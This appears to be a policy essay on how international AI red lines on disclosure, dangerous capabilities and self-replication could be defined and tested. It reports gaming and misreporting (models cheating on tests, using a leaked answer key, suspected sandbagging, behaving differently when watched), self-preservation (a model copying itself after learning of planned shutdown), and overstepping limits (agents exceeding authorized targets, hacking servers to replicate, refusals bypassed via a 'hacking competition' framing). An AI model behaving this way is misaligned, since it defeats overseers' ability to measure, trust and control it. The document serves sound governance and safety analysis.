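The first sentence requires a notice and bans false denials, so complying with one requirement doesn't excuse breaching the other. It is a behaviour prohibition, and the second sentence adds a use prohibition for the people behind the system. The clause leaves imitation of real people to a separate rule on consent or labelling, because announcing that a voice is artificial doesn't give anyone permission to copy it.

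"Sincerely" is the least precise word. A rule of thumb would help, such as requiring a true answer whenever it is unclear whether the question is part of a story. This would occasionally spoil a role-play, but that is a minor drawback. States would also have to decide whether to keep the exception for obvious cases. Removing it would make the rule easier to apply but would lead to some pointless notices in video games.

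Compliance is unusually easy to test. An inspector can call a company's phone agent, listen for the announcement and ask whether it is human, without access to the model's weights or the company's records. A recording of the call is enough to show whether the agent identified itself and what it answered. The clause also applies equally to weak and strong models, so nobody has to measure a model's abilities or agree on what level is dangerous.

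A recording of a system denying that it is AI proves a breach only if the inspector already knows that the speaker was an AI system, which is easy to establish for a product on the market but not for an anonymous account. Recordings also can't prove that a system will never deny being AI, however many conversations they cover. Compliance would be easier to guarantee if the rule required a notice that the model doesn't control, rather than good behaviour by the model.

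### Whether the harm is serious enough

Someone could reasonably object that chatbots that pass as human don't belong in the same treaty as nuclear launch. The organizers of the Global Call write that the primary purpose of red lines is to prevent "the most severe and potentially irreversible harms", and a customer who mistakes a helpdesk chatbot for a person usually suffers very little. The EU seems to agree. Its AI Act does not ban undisclosed chatbots outright but places them in a separate category of transparency risks, which national authorities police with fines.

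Supporters of the red line can point to the combined effect of many deceptions. One company could run a million fake friends or relatives at once, and people who can no longer trust a phone call are worse off even if no scammer ever calls them. Victims and operators will often be in different countries, which is a good reason for international rules. But the worst of these uses are already crimes, or fall under the Global Call's separate line on manipulating large populations. Requiring systems like Anna to disclose that they are AI would do little to stop a fraudster who is already breaking the law.

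Disclosure is also hard to call a rule that holds "under any circumstances", because it already has exceptions. The AI Act lets police use undercover AI agents where the law authorizes them. The guidelines exempt researchers testing whether people can tell a spoken AI system from a human, since disclosure would ruin the experiment. Both exceptions are sensible, but they are typical of consumer protection rules. An international disclosure rule would be useful, and governments could probably write one soon, but it would fit better in a separate agreement on technical and consumer standards than in a short list of things that nobody may ever do.

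## What a capability test must show before a treaty can rely on it

The red lines on self-replication and weapons of mass destruction are harder to check than a disclosure rule, which an inspector can verify with a phone call. Much of the proposed wording of these red lines concerns what an AI system can do, so someone has to measure that ability, and governments would have to accept the result even when it counted against their own companies.

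AI companies already test for dangerous abilities under their safety frameworks. In these documents, a developer names the abilities it worries about, sets capability thresholds for them, and promises certain safeguards or security measures once a model reaches a threshold. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have published frameworks since then, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's framework has a High and a Critical level. The blogger Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company recently placed GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for AI self-improvement.

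Under these frameworks, the developer sets the threshold, chooses most of the tests and announces the result. A treaty would need a test that gives roughly the same result when two rival governments each run it.

### How testers measure an ability

Suppose a treaty banned the release of any model able to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Testers would have to make five choices:

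1. Tasks. Testers can't attack real companies, so they build practice networks. If these are easier to break into than real ones, the test will exaggerate the model's ability.
2. Harness. This is the software around the model in a test, which gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model without one only produces text.
3. Elicitation. Testers try to get the model to show its full ability, through better prompts, better tools and further training. With a careless prompt, a skilled model can look harmless.
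4. Scoring. Testers decide what counts as success. A model might get into the network but fail to copy the file it was looking for.
5. Threshold. Testers decide how often the model must succeed, and on which tasks, before they call it "able".

The treaty's wording settles none of these choices, and recent tests show how much difference each can make.

### Scoring

One widely used measure of AI ability is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, developed for software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

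In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

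| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

If a treaty banned models with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal under the first method and illegal under the other two. All three methods are defensible. Counting a stolen answer as a failure makes sense in a programming test, because stealing it doesn't show that the model can write the program. In a hacking test, though, a model that breaks into the scoring software has demonstrated some of the skill the treaty is meant to limit. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, even though that method sounds neutral.

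METR considered none of the three numbers robust, but it still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That expert judgment may well have been sound, but a government whose leading company faced a ban could easily dispute it. A treaty's testing rules could at least specify in advance how to treat cheating for each ability.

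### Harnesses and elicitation

An even simpler change, using a different harness, can make a large difference to a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

With ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The other harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so the model could reuse its earlier work. The choice of harness affected the score more than the reasoning effort setting did. With the second harness and reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7%, well above its best result with the standard harness.

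Such scores are easy to misread. Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower score came from the standard harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake. OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

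ARC Prize now publishes results from both a common harness and the developer's own, because the first is better for comparing models and the second gives a better idea of what a model can do. A treaty on dangerous abilities should give more weight to the second result, since a criminal would use the best tools available. But this makes compliance unstable, because a model that passed the test could later be over the line if someone publishes a better harness, even if its weights haven't changed.

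Identical prompts don't elicit every model's capabilities equally well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can tell tests from real use. They found that questions that worked very well on one model could do little better than chance on others, so they chose the best questions for each model separately. A treaty that required one fixed set of prompts would underestimate some models, even though it would formally treat them all equally.

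### Models that recognize a test

A more serious problem is that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them. To study this, Li and colleagues gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors.

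A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. The researchers treat their results as an upper bound, which also assumes that the models answered honestly. But models can recognize tests without saying so. Anthropic looked for signs of recognition in its models' internal activity and found them in about 26% of problems in a coding test, 16% of a test on destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and discusses what they mean for safety claims.

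Recognizing a test can also change how a model behaves. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, altered models' reasoning about whether they were being tested. The models took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and fewer when they introduced it. This is good evidence that a model's apparent honesty can depend partly on recognizing that it is being tested.

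A model that recognizes a test can also score higher as a result. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was facing BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. For dangerous abilities, the greater worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. One group of outside testers found large improvements in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology abilities, while another found a mixture of gains and losses. Zvi suspects that the model noticed the tests and held back, but this is a guess. Differences between the tests could also explain the disagreement, and we can't tell from the published scores whether he is right.

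Vishwarupe and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how a model's ability to recognize a test can reverse the result. Suppose the legal limit for scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own) is 10% of runs, and a model schemes in 5% of test runs. If it schemes 20 percentage points more often when it doesn't suspect a test, its real rate is 25%, so it passes easily despite being far over the limit.

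To find out whether a model behaves differently when it seems to be tested, testers would have to run the same task in settings that look like tests and settings that look like ordinary use, and compare the results. Averaging more test runs doesn't reveal this difference. For some dangerous tasks, no convincing version of ordinary use exists, because the task occurs only in tests.

### Whether the tasks stand for the ability

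As models improve, testers run out of tasks that are hard enough. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, it had 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only 5 and estimated the times for the rest. Longer tasks are expensive to build, and testers have to pay skilled people to spend days on each. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, testers can tell that its ability is above a certain level but not how far above.

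The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A treaty that limited models to ten times some starting time horizon would be strict or lenient depending on the starting point.

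In a further METR update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers to judge, and the researchers found none of the designs useful. Most tests consist of work that can be checked automatically, and models seem to be weaker at other kinds of work.

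Test scores may therefore exaggerate what models can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. His argument concerns ordinary office and research work, though, and the messiness of real work might not hold back a hacker who can try a thousand networks and needs to get into only one.

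*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that inspectors might confirm that a model scored below a treaty's limit on a particular test, but someone would still have to show separately that the limit prevents the harm.

### Testing with or without safeguards

A model may fail a hacking test because it can't hack or because its safeguards make it refuse. To tell which, testers need a version without the safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with the usual guardrails removed.

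After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. Its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra in none. The 48% is useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't show how often a customer's agent would do the same with the safeguards on.

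Customers don't all get the same safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned to offer a small group of approved users a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. A treaty would have to specify which version testers use. They should test the model without safeguards for a capability prohibition, and every version the developer offers, including the one for approved users, for a behaviour prohibition.

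### Errors from chance

Even with ideal tasks and a system performing at its full ability, testers can get the wrong answer by chance. Suppose the treaty says that a system is "able" to break into networks if it succeeds at least 50% of the time. Testers run the system against 20 practice networks and conclude that it has crossed the line if it breaks into 10 or more.

Take a system that really succeeds 40% of the time and is therefore legal. If the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly *k* successes is

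> C(20, *k*) × 0.4<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.6<sup>20−*k*</sup>

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* networks out of 20. For 10 successes, this is 184,756 × 0.4<sup>10</sup> × 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or 11.7%. The chance of 11 is 7.1%, of 12 is 3.5%, and of 13 or more is 2.1%. Adding these together, the testers would wrongly find the system over the line about 24% of the time.

For a system that succeeds 60% of the time, the same calculation, using 0 to 9 successes, gives a 13% chance that the testers wrongly clear it. Although 40% and 60% are equally far from the line, the two error rates differ because a score of exactly 10 counts as crossing.

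With 200 networks and a pass mark of 100, the results are much better:

| True success rate | Correct verdict | Chance of the wrong verdict, 20 tasks | Chance of the wrong verdict, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Under the line | 24% | 0.3% |
| 48% | Under the line | 52% | 31% |
| 60% | Over the line | 13% | 0.2% |

The second row shows that a larger test still can't reliably classify a system close to the line. Two hundred tasks also provide much less evidence if they are variations on the same ten networks, because a system that can break into one variant can probably break into the others.

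Adding tasks doesn't correct the other errors. If a poor harness reduces a system's success rate from 60% to 40%, testers with 20 tasks will wrongly clear it about three times in four. With 200 tasks, they will wrongly clear it almost every time and be much more confident in the result.

### Why absence is hard to prove

If a model breaks into a well-defended practice network under fair conditions, that shows it can. The testers don't need to know how the model works, and a weaker result from another laboratory doesn't invalidate theirs. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish claims that a model can do something, which hold even if the model recognized the test, from claims that it stays below a limit, which may not.

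Failing a capability test proves much less than passing one. A system that succeeds 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing every task in a 20-task test, but an attacker who used it ten times would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The system might also have failed for reasons other than chance, such as the prompt, the harness, its safeguards or sandbagging, and testers can't try every prompt.

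Developers sometimes write that they "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic gave roughly this reason in May 2025 for releasing Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, though it had not established that the model needed them. The phrase describes what the testers know, and another developer with the same results could write, just as truthfully, that it had found no evidence of a dangerous ability.

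A treaty has to specify whether a model is legal when its developer "cannot rule out" that it can break into networks. The model is legal if the treaty bans only models that testers have shown to have this ability. It is illegal if the treaty bans every model that hasn't been shown to lack it. The words "capable of" in the Global Call's FAQ don't indicate which rule the organizers want.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

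States have agreed to an exact limit before and disputed the measurements used to check it. In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. The wording of the limit was almost unambiguous, but neither country could directly measure the yield of the other's explosions.

American analysts estimated Soviet yields from the strength of the seismic waves. They had calibrated this method largely in Nevada, but the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmitted the waves more efficiently, so the same explosion looked larger there. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the tests were consistent with the limit. Under the original treaty, the two countries would exchange geological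 data and the yields of some past explosions only after ratification, which the United States delayed partly because it didn't trust the measurements.

In 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site with instruments close to the blast. They then agreed on a new protocol that allowed such measurements, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990. Before then, both had said they would respect the limit. They had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because designers couldn't predict yields exactly.

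The limit was therefore useful long before anyone could enforce it with confidence. Negotiators of an AI treaty could copy the allowance for small errors and the joint experiments, in which two governments would test the same model and find out why their results differed. But an explosion has a single true yield, and the disputed seismic estimates were typically uncertain by about a factor of two. METR's highest and lowest estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of more than 20, and even with better instruments, negotiators would still have to decide whether cheating should count.

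A current dispute looks similar. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and thought the threshold had apparently been crossed. METR's range extends well to either side of the threshold, so its estimate can't settle whether Anthropic has reached it.

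Outsiders can't easily check it either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. A government would probably say the same about its own companies' models.

### Acting on uncertain results

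Waiting for a reliable test is risky, because a model might acquire a dangerous ability before anyone can measure it properly. Governments could act earlier if they made the consequences of a positive result milder. A treaty might require stronger security and further independent testing when a model reaches a first threshold, and ban release only at a higher one. A false alarm at the first threshold would then delay a developer by some weeks and cost it some money, and states would have less reason to dispute each result.

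Testers could also add a safety margin. In the example with 20 networks, they could raise the alarm at 7 successes instead of 10. The chance of wrongly clearing a system with a 60% success rate would fall from 13% to less than 1%, but they would also raise the alarm about 75% of the time for a permitted system with a 40% success rate. This tradeoff is reasonable if the alarm leads to another test, but not if it leads to a permanent ban.

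The strongest remedy is to put the burden of proof on the developer, as the article on the OECD's site proposes. Developers have the weights, the training records and the staff who know how to get the best performance from a model, so they can produce evidence more easily than a foreign inspector can. They would also no longer benefit from testing badly, because they could not cite a lack of evidence they had never looked for. A treaty could treat a developer's refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation offers a precedent for this.

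A strict version of this rule would ban nearly every advanced model. Segerie's idea of capping the probability of catastrophe, borrowed from nuclear power, is hard to apply to AI. As Jackson and colleagues explain, nuclear engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the probability of each. But general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, and experts have not agreed on a standard method for modelling their risks.

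A treaty could define what counts as enough evidence. For a ban on models that can hack, it might require two independent teams to test the model without safeguards, each free to choose its own prompts and harness, on at least 200 practice networks that the developer hadn't seen. It could also set rules for handling cheating, require a comparison of the model's results in test-like and realistic settings, and make the clearance expire after six months or when a much better harness appeared. A model that passed could still be dangerous, but two governments could agree on whether it had passed.

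## Self-replication and self-improvement without authorization

People disagree about how easy a red line on self-replication would be to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's site, treats it as easier to define than a red line on power-seeking, because copying involves identifiable actions. Oliver Habryka, however, saw only test scores that keep rising.

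The article describes an act, whereas Habryka was describing an ability. An AI system either copied itself onto another computer or it didn't, but its ability to do so comes in degrees. Similarly, people could argue about whether a burglar who can open 40% of the locks in a town is "able" to pick locks, but whether he broke into a particular house has a yes-or-no answer. How precise the red line can be therefore depends on whether a treaty bans the act or the ability.

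The Global Call for AI Red Lines would prohibit systems "capable of" replicating themselves "without explicit human authorization", which combines an ability with a permission. A system that can copy itself when someone tells it to can usually also do so when nobody has. Read literally, then, the words about authorization add almost nothing, and the red line bans almost every system that can copy itself. The wording may be intended to allow models with a technical lock, such as one that can't copy itself until a person enters a password.

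The IDAIS wording, "approval and assistance", partly avoids this problem. Whether a system needs a person's help to copy itself is a property of the system that testers can check.

### What counts as a copy

An AI agent needs its weights, software that runs them, and a harness. It may also have instructions and notes saved from earlier work. The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, working replica of the weights, application code and runtime environment onto other machines without human supervision. The definition leaves out the notes, which seems right. A copy without them might have no record of which customers it had been serving, but it would have the same abilities.

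To replicate itself, an agent has to copy more than its harness. If an agent uses a model hosted on OpenAI's servers and copies only its harness to a new computer, the new agent still sends every request to OpenAI, which can cut off both agents at once. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University therefore tested only models that they could run on their own machines. They require a copy to have the same functionality as the original and to be separate from it, so that the copy keeps running if someone shuts the original down.

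Some cases fit this definition less clearly. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous AI abilities, in which agents had to install a model on another computer. Most sent the file across, but a few noticed that the same weights were publicly available on the website Hugging Face and downloaded them from there. This produced the same result without transferring anything from the original computer. A definition should therefore depend on which model ends up running on the other computer, not on how its weights got there.

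An AI system could also replicate by training a new model instead of copying its own weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model cannot normally read its own weights, though an agent with access to the weights file can copy it like any other file. The paper studies models that write out the code and training material for an offspring, which then has to do the same. The models tested are tiny, with at most 1.2 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so the results show little about whether a large model could reproduce this way.

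The IDAIS statement covers exact copies and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Without the quoted words, a developer could argue that a slightly retrained model was a different system. "Similar" is a matter of degree, though, and drafters would probably have to settle what counts with examples, such as a copy that an agent has compressed to fit a smaller computer.

Researchers disagree most about how long a copy has to last. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, an early paper by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, treated copying as one part of a larger ability that also included acquiring resources and adapting to new difficulties. An agent with that ability could earn money, rent computers and keep going after people tried to stop it. The Fudan definition requires only a working, separate copy.

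The difference affects whether anyone has already crossed the line. The Global Call's FAQ cites a forecast that AI systems could become able to replicate and proliferate on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median of 2027. The Fudan group had announced in December 2024 that two systems had already crossed the red line. Both claims can be true, because a copy that runs on a laboratory's spare computer may be unable to keep itself running anywhere else.

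### Who can authorize a copy

In the Global Call's wording, a copy is acceptable if a human has explicitly authorized it. Three cases show how much this leaves open.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to check a thousand files, and the agent starts 20 more instances of the same model to share the work. If the model runs on its developer's servers, no weights move, and the developer can end every instance at once. By the Fudan group's test, this isn't replication. But suppose the user's employer has installed the model on its own machines, and the agent sets it up on 20 more of them. Each machine now holds a full copy, so the copy's legality depends on permission, and the user never mentioned copies.

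The employer may have allowed the agent to start up to 50 helpers on the company's machines. This standing permission should count as authorization, because the company has decided how many copies there may be and where they may run. If the treaty required approval for each copy, somebody would end up approving requests without reading them, like the officers who approve air strikes at a glance. A general goal, such as "keep the website running whatever happens", should not count as authorization, because an agent could use it to justify copying itself to a rented server in another country, even if its owner had never considered that possibility.

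In the second case, a thief steals a model's weights from a laboratory and runs the model on his own server. The AI system hasn't copied itself, so the red line doesn't apply, and the case falls under theft law and rules on how well laboratories secure their weights. The thief then orders the model to spread to other people's computers. Air and colleagues consider this one of the most pressing dangers, but the thief is human, his order is explicit, and the Global Call doesn't require that the human have any right to give that order.

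The third case is automatic scaling. When a chatbot gets busy in the evening, ordinary control software starts more servers running the same model, then shuts them down at night. Nobody approves each copy. If "AI system" means only the model, the system has not replicated itself, because the control software made the copies. If the term covers the whole product, including the control software, the system has replicated itself with only a standing permission, and a strict reader could object to a practice that every large AI company relies on.

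The case gets harder when the company gives this job to an agent that runs on the same model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes experiments in which agents had to keep a service running as demand changed. In a later version, an automated process kept shutting down parts of the service to free resources. An agent that starts five more copies within its quota is doing what the company wants. The researchers were concerned about agents that ignore quotas or instructions not to spread. Whether an agent has done so is usually a clear question if somebody set a quota.

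### A clause about acts and a clause about abilities

A ban on the act might read:

> No AI system shall set up a working copy of itself on a computer unless the system's operator and whoever is entitled to use that computer have both agreed beforehand to such copies and to a limit on their number. No one shall design, instruct or knowingly allow a system to break this rule. A working copy is any running system with the same or similar abilities that would keep running if the original stopped.

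This is a behaviour prohibition, with a use prohibition in its second sentence. The permitted helpers and the automatic scaling comply, but the thief's order to spread to other people's computers does not, because their owners never agreed. Oddly, the thief complies if he has the model copy itself to a second server of his own, because he operates the system and owns the computer. Drafters could fix this by requiring a lawful operator.

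A ban on the ability might read:

> No one shall release an AI system that, without its safeguards or human help, can set up a working copy of itself on a computer it has no permission to use, in more than an agreed share of attempts on an agreed test.

This rule applies to developers and uses the word "help" instead of "authorization". It doesn't matter whether the agent with 20 helpers had permission, because compliance depends only on the model's test result.

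The clause about acts has the smaller wording gap. An investigator with full records could establish who started a copy, where, and who had agreed to it. But a state can enforce the clause only after a system has copied itself, when some of the copies may be out of reach. Investigators may also lack records. According to Air and colleagues, a copying agent leaves signs such as very large file transfers and unusual activity on graphics chips, but companies that use AI produce the same signs every day. In their experiment, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while a typical organization takes ten days to notice an intruder.

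The clause about abilities is appealing because governments could enforce it before a model is released. But two states could not apply it until they agreed on a test and on the share of attempts at which a model must succeed to count as having the ability, and the choice of test matters far more than the share.

The Future Society reports that experts at the Athens Roundtable discussed another approach, which was to deny advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them and to large financial and cloud computing services. An inspector could check compliance with this rule fairly easily by looking at an agent's accounts and passwords. But the rule would also forbid the scaling agent and many ordinary agents that manage cloud services for businesses, so companies would probably demand exceptions. Some participants doubted that it would work, because a capable model might find a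 weakness in its computing environment or persuade a person to get it access.

### What the experiments measured

Researchers have tested self-replication in several ways since 2024. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) repeats the Fudan group's study with more models. *RepliBench*, published the same year by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), splits the ability into four parts: obtaining the weights, setting them up on new computers, getting the money or computing power to run them, and keeping the copies going. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares models over two years on some of these tasks.

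| Test | What the system had to do | What the testers provided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Start a separate copy on the same computer | An order to replicate, and a folder with the system's code and weights | 5 of 10 trials with Meta's Llama 3.1; 9 of 10 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Start a separate copy on a device within reach | An order to replicate, and a device with only basic software | 11 of 32 systems succeeded |
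| RepliBench, 2025 | Complete separate parts of the process | Simulated banks, cloud companies and other services | Best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of 20 kinds of task |
| UK AISI, Trends Report | Complete 11 of those 20 kinds of task | The same | Under 5% for the best model in early 2023; over 60% for two models by summer 2025 |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Break into a server and leave a working copy there | An order to do so, and the address of a poorly protected server | Up to 33% with the model's own weights; up to 81% with another model's |

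The title of the Fudan group's 2024 paper says that AI systems had "surpassed" the red line. Critics replied that the set-up had made copying easy. The system started in the folder that held its own files, on a machine with eight powerful processors and enough room for two copies, and nobody was trying to stop it. Ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades under worse conditions. Some trials still went badly. Llama once started a dummy program and treated it as the copy's model, and one system shut down its own model while clearing what it took to be a conflict.

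Both the group and its critics were partly right. The two systems had crossed the Global Call's line as literally written, because they could copy themselves without help. But they had not broken a ban on unauthorized copying, because the researchers had told them to "replicate yourself", and they had not shown that they could escape anyone's control.

The 2025 study addressed some of the criticism. The systems had to get past a login on the target device and install missing software, although the device was simulated inside the group's server. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% of trials for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Pan and colleagues also observed a system that copied itself without being told to, after learning during an unrelated task that people meant to shut it down. This is much closer to what the red line is meant to prevent.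 A ban on the act of self-replication would cover it on any sensible reading, but we can infer little about how often it would happen from the success rate in the main experiment.

UK AISI defines self-replication as models creating new copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so". But the RepliBench tasks tell models what to do, so the rise from under 5% to over 60% shows greater skill but doesn't measure how often a model would copy itself unprompted. Air and colleagues note that the institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests. They also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running.

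The 60% is also an average over separate tasks. If a real escape needed four steps, and a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each, it would complete all four in 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or 13%, of attempts. The average could also hide a step that always fails. When UK AISI first ran RepliBench, no model could pass the identity check that a bank might require, so a model could have scored very well overall and still been unable to open an account. UK AISI argued that a model that can't do all the parts probably can't replicate, but it didn't claim that a model that can do them all will succeed in combining them. In December 2025 it still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

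A threshold also depends on how testers count attempts. RepliBench scores a model by its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds in 6.7% of single attempts has about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.933<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.5). Counting this way is reasonable for a danger that needs to happen only once, but a treaty that set the threshold at "50%" without specifying the number of tries could mean 50% per try or 50% over ten tries.

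### Copying onto a computer that someone else controls

In the 2026 study by Air and colleagues, models had to break into a computer before copying themselves onto it, whereas earlier experiments had given them access. Among models copying their own weights, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B did best, producing a working copy in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse. Anyone can download this model, and it runs on a single large processor. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave it one prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and installed itself there, and its copies did the same in Finland and then India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human involvement.

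Models from Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't copy themselves because those companies keep the weights on their own servers, so the models installed a Qwen model on the server instead. Results for Anthropic's models rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to 16% for Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 81% for Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

These figures partly undercut Habryka's objection that no natural threshold exists. The rise was so steep that each of the three models would have received the same verdict under a 40% limit as under a 60% limit. An arbitrary limit does less harm when an ability develops within a few months, because models cross almost any limit at about the same time. The choice of test would have affected the verdict much more. If the treaty's test had required a model to copy its own weights, all three would have scored zero, because none had access to its own weights.

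The targets were also far easier than most real ones. The researchers built each server's web application with a single known weakness and no further defences, and they left login details where an intruder could find them. They gave the agent the server's address and made sure the machine had the processors to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the internet is probably the main obstacle to replication outside a laboratory, but they didn't test whether the agent could do it.

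The success rate also depends on whether refusals are counted as failures. A larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in 9, so its success rate is 7% if refusals are counted and 19% if they are excluded. For a ban on the ability, the 19% is the better figure, because anyone who downloads the model can train it not to refuse. The researchers sometimes got around refusals just by describing the task as a hacking competition.

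If the agreed test for a capability clause is as easy as this one, the treaty bans models that are already on thousands of computers and that no government can recall. A harder test could require a system to find a well-defended computer by itself and keep its copies running for a month while people try to remove them. That would measure what people fear, but nobody has built such a test, and running a realistic one would be risky.

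AI companies' safety frameworks offer negotiators less help than the Global Call suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved away from a threshold for replication, as Air and colleagues describe. Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. Negotiators therefore have no current threshold from either company to copy, and the companies made these changes while models' measured ability to replicate was rising.

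### How much improvement is significant

The same red line covers systems that can "significantly" improve themselves without authorization. The first difficulty is defining improvement. Engineers at AI companies already use models to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next model. The Athens participants observed that AI-driven self-improvement had already begun, and that because it is continuous, any limit would be technically and politically contentious. If the treaty banned all of it, ordinary AI research would have to stop. The rule's meaning therefore depends on how "significantly" is defined, since no other word separates the forbidden kind of self-improvement from the rest.

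The word "themselves" is also hard to apply. A model that helps build its successor hasn't changed itself, but the IDAIS wording would still cover it because the successor is a new system of greater ability. An agent can also get much better at a task without any change to its weights, by saving useful notes or rewriting its own harness.

The proposed Athens ban on systems that update their own weights in real time is clearer, because an engineer can check whether a system does this. But unless drafters limited the ban to advanced models, it would apply to a phone keyboard that learns its owner's favourite words. It would also leave out the case that worries people most, in which AI systems do the research for a new model that the company then trains in the usual way.

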